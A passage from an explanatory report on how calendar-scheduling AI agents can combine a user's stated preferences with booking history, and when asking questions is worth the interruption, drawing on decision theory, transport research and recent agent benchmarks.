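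Stretching the scale makes the order of the costs clearer but changes the trade-offs between them. Suppose one slot requires two people each to move an errand with a cost of 2, and another requires one person to move an errand with a cost of 3. The second slot is better, with a total cost of 3 rather than 4. But the stretched scale displays a cost of 2 as 10 and a cost of 3 as 100, so the displayed totals are 20 and 100. Agents that tried to minimise the displayed costs would therefore choose the first slot and incur an excess cost of 1. Some of the excess cost in the varied tasks may come from how the costs were displayed. A designer who exaggerates a user's scores to make a model respond to them could cause the same kind of error.

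### The missing comparison

None of these three benchmarks tests the same agent on the same decisions with a true, a stated and an inferred value function. CalConflictBench has no run with the true priorities, and the published results of the other two don't include runs with stated or inferred values that might be wrong. Comparing results across the benchmarks can't replace such a test, because the benchmarks use different models, tasks and measures.

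Such a test would distinguish losses due to weak negotiation or reasoning from losses due to using stated or inferred values instead of the true ones. If an agent averaged 0.70 with the true values, 0.60 with stated ones and 0.50 with inferred ones, the first loss would be 0.30, and the second would be 0.10 with stated values or 0.20 with inferred ones. The two could also interact, as when a determined negotiator insists on 9:00, so the test would need both weak and strong agents.

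Microsoft Research's software could supply part of this experiment. *Running benchmarks*, Microsoft's documentation for the tests, describes a setting, on by default, that shares the user's scheduling preferences with the agent. Turning it off could provide a baseline for an agent that doesn't know what its user wants. But each task covers only one day, so the agent has no calendar history to learn from, and the tasks include no descriptions of preferences in the invented users' own words. Researchers would have to add months of bookings, including some that users made under pressure, and statements as vague as real people's. If a language model wrote those statements from the true preference scores, they would probably be clearer and more complete than a real user's.

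Outside scheduling, Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment comes closest to this design because it tested both past choices and written instructions on the same later decisions. But it had no independent true value function, and the agents didn't have to negotiate.

Real people may also be harder to predict than the invented users of CalConflictBench. Even with hour-long interviews, GPT-5 did no better for Su and colleagues' participants than a rule that gave everyone the most common answer. GPT-5 looks much more capable in CalConflictBench, but there it is compared with random choice. Li and colleagues do not report how well a fixed rule, such as always accepting the event with the nearest deadline, would do. If such a rule were right 60% of the time, GPT-5's 65% would be weak evidence that it had learned anything about a particular user.

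## Combining both sources and deciding when to ask

A calendar agent can treat what its user says and what she has booked as evidence about the same value function, and it can ask her when that evidence leaves too much doubt.

### One model for remarks and bookings

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats almost anything a person does or says as a choice from a set of options, made with the logit noise described earlier. To use this model, a designer must specify which options the person had and what each option implies about the agent's behaviour. The options for a booking are the free slots, and the options for a remark are the things the user might have said, each of which stands for the schedules that fit it.

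What a user could have said but didn't can help show what they want. A robot told to stay out of the water could obey by never moving, but as Jeon and colleagues point out, someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, a user who says "I like mornings" could have said "mornings only", so the agent shouldn't rule out 15:00.

To combine the evidence, the agent multiplies the likelihood of the booking history by one more factor:

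P(all the evidence | v) = P(all the bookings | v) × P(remark | v).

Each kind of evidence has its own β, so the agent can treat a casual remark as noisier than a deliberate booking. The multiplication assumes that, given the true values, the errors in the two sources are independent. That assumption fails if the user consults her calendar before she answers, as in Sun and colleagues' survey, and the agent may then count the same evidence twice.

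### A worked update

Suppose the calendar history gives 15:00 a value of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the user's remark gives it 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If both errors are normal and the agent has no other information, Bayes' rule weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

(0.90/0.01 + 0.50/0.04) / (1/0.01 + 1/0.04) = 102.5/125 = 0.82.

The new standard deviation is √(1/125), or about 0.09. The combined estimate is closer to the true value of 0.75 than either source alone. The weights depend on how reliable each source is, whereas PTIME shifted weight from stated to learned values simply because the user kept using the system.

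The same calculation gives a poor estimate for 10:00, where the remark gives the correct value of 0.90 but the biased history gives 0.50. The combined estimate is 0.58, again with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the agent is confident in a figure that is 0.32 too low. Four times as much history would lower the estimate further, to 0.52. The gap of 0.40 between the sources is also only weak evidence of an error, because it is just 1.8 times the standard deviation expected from noise alone.

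One remedy is to allow for bias in the history. If its estimate for each hour may be off by a systematic error with a standard deviation of 0.30, the variance becomes 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. This gives the history a weight of 29%, and more history cannot raise that above 31%. The table applies both versions to the five-slot example.

| Slot | True value | Combined, noise only | Combined, allowing for bias |
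|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 10:00 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 13:00 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 15:00 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 17:00 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

With the allowance, the agent books 10:00 when every slot is free and 15:00 when 10:00 is taken, so it has no regret in either case. With only the stated or only the inferred values, it had regret in at least one case. But the correction works here because the user's remark was right about 10:00. If she had described that hour inaccurately, trusting the remark more would have made the booking worse. The figure of 0.30 also has to come from outside the calendar, for example from knowing that colleagues proposed most of the meetings.

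### Joint estimation in transport research

Transport researchers have combined data on actual and stated choices since about 1990. Records of real journeys can't show how travellers would respond to a service that doesn't exist yet, such as a new class of rail carriage. Researchers can ask about it in surveys, but people may not travel as they say they would. *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden, 2002) describes a model that fits both kinds of data, and reports that it was effective and practical in case studies of how people choose between means of travel.

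Joint estimation assumes that the same preferences underlie stated and real choices but that the amount of noise differs. Suppose a user picks 10:00 over 15:00 at odds of three to one in imagined comparisons and five to one in real bookings. The logarithms of these odds are 1.10 and 1.61, and their ratio, about 0.68, measures how closely her stated choices follow her values compared with her real ones. Suppose she also says, at odds of two to one, that she would choose a walking meeting over a meeting room, but her calendar contains no walking meetings. Dividing ln 2 by 0.68 and converting back to odds gives a prediction of about 2.8 to one for real bookings, which requires data from both sources.

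Ben-Akiva and Morikawa found a similar benefit in a study of intercity rail. Ticket sales showed how many people travelled between each pair of places every month, but not what types of passenger they were. Surveys on the trains recorded passenger type, but with significant errors. Combining the two let the researchers estimate journeys for each type of passenger, with less sampling error and a correction for the surveys' bias. The surveys supplied facts about passengers rather than their preferences, so the study is better evidence for combining imperfect sources in general than for trusting what people say they want.

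A calendar agent could adopt the separate noise scales and estimate everything together, but it should be more careful about which source it treats as biased. Transport models of this kind add bias terms to the stated answers and treat real choices as the unbiased reference. That is reasonable for a traveller who can choose freely between train and car. But if colleagues propose most of a user's meetings, her stated preferences may be less biased than her choices. Adding a free bias term for every hour to both sources would not help, because the data could not show which source caused a disagreement.

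The agent also lacks the large samples that transport researchers have. One user's informative bookings are usually too few to estimate her preferences, her biases and the noise in her choices all at once. The agent's maker could estimate typical noise and bias from many users, so that the agent has to learn only the preferences of each one.

### When a question is worth asking

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a classic rule from decision theory to assistants built on language models. For each possible answer to a question, the agent estimates the value of the option it would then choose. It averages these values over the answers and subtracts the expected value of choosing now. The difference is the expected regret that the question would remove. The agent should ask if this exceeds the burden of interrupting the user. A question has no value if every answer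 would lead to the same booking.

If two slots have true values 0.15 apart and the agent's scores have errors of σ = 0.1, the expected loss from guessing is about 0.022 by the two-option formula. Asking the user removes this loss if they answer correctly, so the agent should ask if the interruption causes a smaller loss than that, and otherwise guess.

That calculation uses the true gap, which an agent never observes. If its scores are 0.15 apart, the chance that it has the order wrong is still 14%, but when the order is wrong, the true gap averages only about 0.07, so the question is worth about 0.010. The table gives the most a question could be worth for different score gaps, assuming all true gaps were equally likely beforehand.

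| Gap between the scores | Chance the order is wrong | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.035 |
| 0.10 | 24% | 0.020 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.010 |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.001 |

If an interruption costs 0.05, the agent should ask only when the two scores are almost equal.

Unreliable answers lower these figures considerably. With a true gap of 0.15, if the user answers wrongly one time in ten and the agent always follows the answer, the expected loss after asking is 0.015, so the question has removed only 0.007. The figures are considerably higher when the agent can reuse the answer. If it would otherwise make the same choice from the same scores for 20 meetings, the expected loss is 20 × 0.022 ≈ 0.43, which justifies asking even a busy user. The agent should therefore ask "Do you generally like 10:00 better than 15:00?" rather than ask about one Tuesday.

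The agent still needs to know how much an interruption bothers the user, on the same scale it uses to rate slots, and it can't learn this from her bookings. She could set the value indirectly, for example by choosing how many questions a week she is willing to answer.

### LookOut: act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook that used this kind of reasoning. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to check.

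The choice depended on six utilities, one for each action when the user did and did not want help. With these invented figures, the thresholds are easy to calculate:

| Action | She wants help | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If p is the probability that she wants help, the expected utilities are 1 − 0.8p for doing nothing, 0.7 + 0.1p for asking, and p for acting. LookOut would do nothing when p is below 33%, ask between 33% and 78%, and act above 78%. If she is concentrating on other work, an unwanted question may be worth only 0.5 instead of 0.7. LookOut would then ask only between 45% and 71%, so it would do nothing more often but also act without asking more often. To prevent the extra actions, its designers would have to lower the utility of an unwanted action too.

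LookOut users could set the two thresholds directly, as users of Kozierok and Maes's agent did, or enter utilities from which the program calculated the thresholds. LookOut also limited the harm from its mistakes. If it could not identify a day and time, it showed the relevant week rather than guessing. It waited longer before offering help with a long message, because Horvitz had found that people wanted more time to read those.

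Horvitz gives no figures for how often LookOut made the right choice. LookOut also estimated whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting, not which hour she preferred, so it demonstrates the asking rule but does not test a value function over slots.

### What corrections leave out

When the user moves or declines a meeting the agent has booked, Jeon and colleagues' model treats this as another choice. If she moves a meeting from 15:00 to 10:00, she has chosen 10:00 over 15:00. How she intervenes may also be informative, since declining a meeting outright suggests that a different hour would not have satisfied her.

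Leaving a booking alone is also a choice, and it is as easy to misread as accepting an invitation. In a logit model, the odds that she moves the meeting depend on

β × (gain from moving − cost of moving).

With the earlier figures of 10.7 for β, 0.15 for the gain from moving to 10:00 and 0.20 for the cost of moving, she moves the meeting about 37% of the time and leaves it at 15:00 the other 63%. An agent that ignores the cost of moving would infer that 15:00 is better than 10:00 by 0.05. It would underestimate the gain by 0.20, the cost it left out, and more weeks without a move would make it more certain of the wrong answer.

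The agent cannot infer from her corrections how much effort it takes her to move a meeting, because her choice depends only on the difference between the gain and the effort. But the agent can reduce that effort. If she could move the meeting with one tap, an effort of 0.02 on the same scale as the gain, she would do so about 80% of the time. The agent could also randomly pick a few bookings she hasn't changed and ask whether another free hour would have been better.

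Explicit ratings have the same problem. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to whether it did better or worse than they expected. A user who expected a 17:00 meeting may give 15:00 a thumbs-up even though they would have preferred 10:00, which was free.

### Experiments with agents that can ask

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how agents choose between using a user's history and asking questions. It gave agents 130 phone tasks with missing details, together with a record of 3,051 actions by an invented user. Agents could work out some of the details from the record, but had to ask a simulated user for the others. For example, an agent told to book the user's "usual restaurant" for tomorrow could identify the restaurant from the record, but had to ask for the time and the number of guests.

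Ning and colleagues tested seven models on tasks that contained an average of 0.89 details only the user knew. The models asked between 0.08 and 0.35 questions per task. The best, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. Some agents noticed that a detail was missing and guessed, while others didn't notice and left the app's default travel dates in place. The researchers then had two models look for missing details and ask about them before starting.

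| Model and procedure | Questions per task | Tasks fully correct | User-only details asked for | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, asks when it chooses | 0.24 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asks before starting | 1.37 | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asks when it chooses | 0.21 | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asks before starting | 0.84 | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

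Claude Sonnet 5 asked about eight additional questions for each additional task it got correct, and Qwen asked about seven. That many questions are worth asking when a mistake would be serious, such as a wrong flight, but not when it would be minor, such as a slightly inconvenient coffee meeting.

With more history, Qwen inferred preferences better but asked for fewer of the details that only the user knew. The share it asked for fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with the full history. A calendar agent could make the same mistake by treating a long record of meetings as if it covered this week's circumstances.

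Ning and colleagues revised weak or mixed histories until each supported a clear preference, which removed the hardest cases for a calendar agent. Their benchmark therefore tests whether an agent looks in the right place for a preference, but not how well it weighs a user's remark against a biased history.

A test by Dong and colleagues comes closer to combining stated and inferred preferences. An agent saw five of a user's past flight choices, could ask questions, and then predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across all their tasks, the agent's rule for deciding when to ask matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty per question was high, averaging −0.96 in a guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20, while an agent that asked nothing scored zero. The rule relies on the model's probability estimates,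 which were less accurate for medical diagnoses than for animals. The optimizer's curse may also contribute, because the agent asks the question with the highest estimated value, and the highest estimate is likely to be too high.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, found less benefit from a similar rule. In customer-service tasks with eight models, the rule neither reduced the burden on users nor improved the reward per question. However, it estimated how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, and an answer can reveal a lot without changing the final choice. A strict limit on questions worked better. Without a strict limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session and earned an average reward of 49.4 out of 100.

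| Limit on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Reward points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Some models benefited much more from asking questions than others. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. A sensible limit on questions therefore depends on the model as well as the user's patience.

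The timing of a question matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by withholding information from agents and supplying it at set points during a task. On one set of tool-use tasks where the goal was withheld, at least one of three attempts succeeded in 78% of cases when agents received the goal a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. The last figure was about the same as when they never received it. A calendar agent has a similar deadline when it sends the invitation, because changing the time afterwards also disrupts the other invitees.

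Simulated users answered the questions in these experiments, and their behaviour affects the results. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, a procedure that reviewed each question beforehand raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points when users disclosed only what they were asked about. The same procedure lowered the reward by 2.5 points when users followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody knows which behaviour is closer to that of real people arranging meetings.

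### Fatigue, privacy and easy approval

Users may get tired of questions and stop answering carefully. Pointless questions seem to be more tiring than long ones. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. The annotators usually found the conversation whose questions were less useful more tiring, while the number of words in the questions predicted their judgments little better than chance. But the annotators only read the conversations, which is easier than answering scheduling questions between meetings. An agent can avoid some pointless questions by remembering earlier answers.

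Learning from calendar history can expose private information. One test calendar in *Capable but Careless* (2026) contains a cancer follow-up, a harassment complaint and an interview with a competitor. When a colleague asked when the user was busy, Claude Opus 4.7 shared the times and left out the titles. This was the right behaviour, but it is a single published case, and it protected the user only from her colleague, since the agent still read the titles. For many estimates, an agent needs only the hour, the organiser and the free slots, so its designers could withhold the titles from the part that learns preferences. Dong and colleagues warn that questions can also draw out sensitive information, so asking is not automatically more private. A user may prefer an agent that infers she is busy on Thursdays to one that asks why.

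Some users approve almost anything the agent proposes. Suppose the agent is 86% sure that 10:00 is the better of two slots, and its user approves 95% of good proposals and 85% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, her approval raises the agent's confidence only to about 87%, so it has interrupted her and learned almost nothing. The agent can instead ask "10:00 or 15:00?" without recommending either, so that she has to choose. She may still pick whichever comes first, but if the agent randomizes the order, it can measure how often she does that and discount her answers accordingly.
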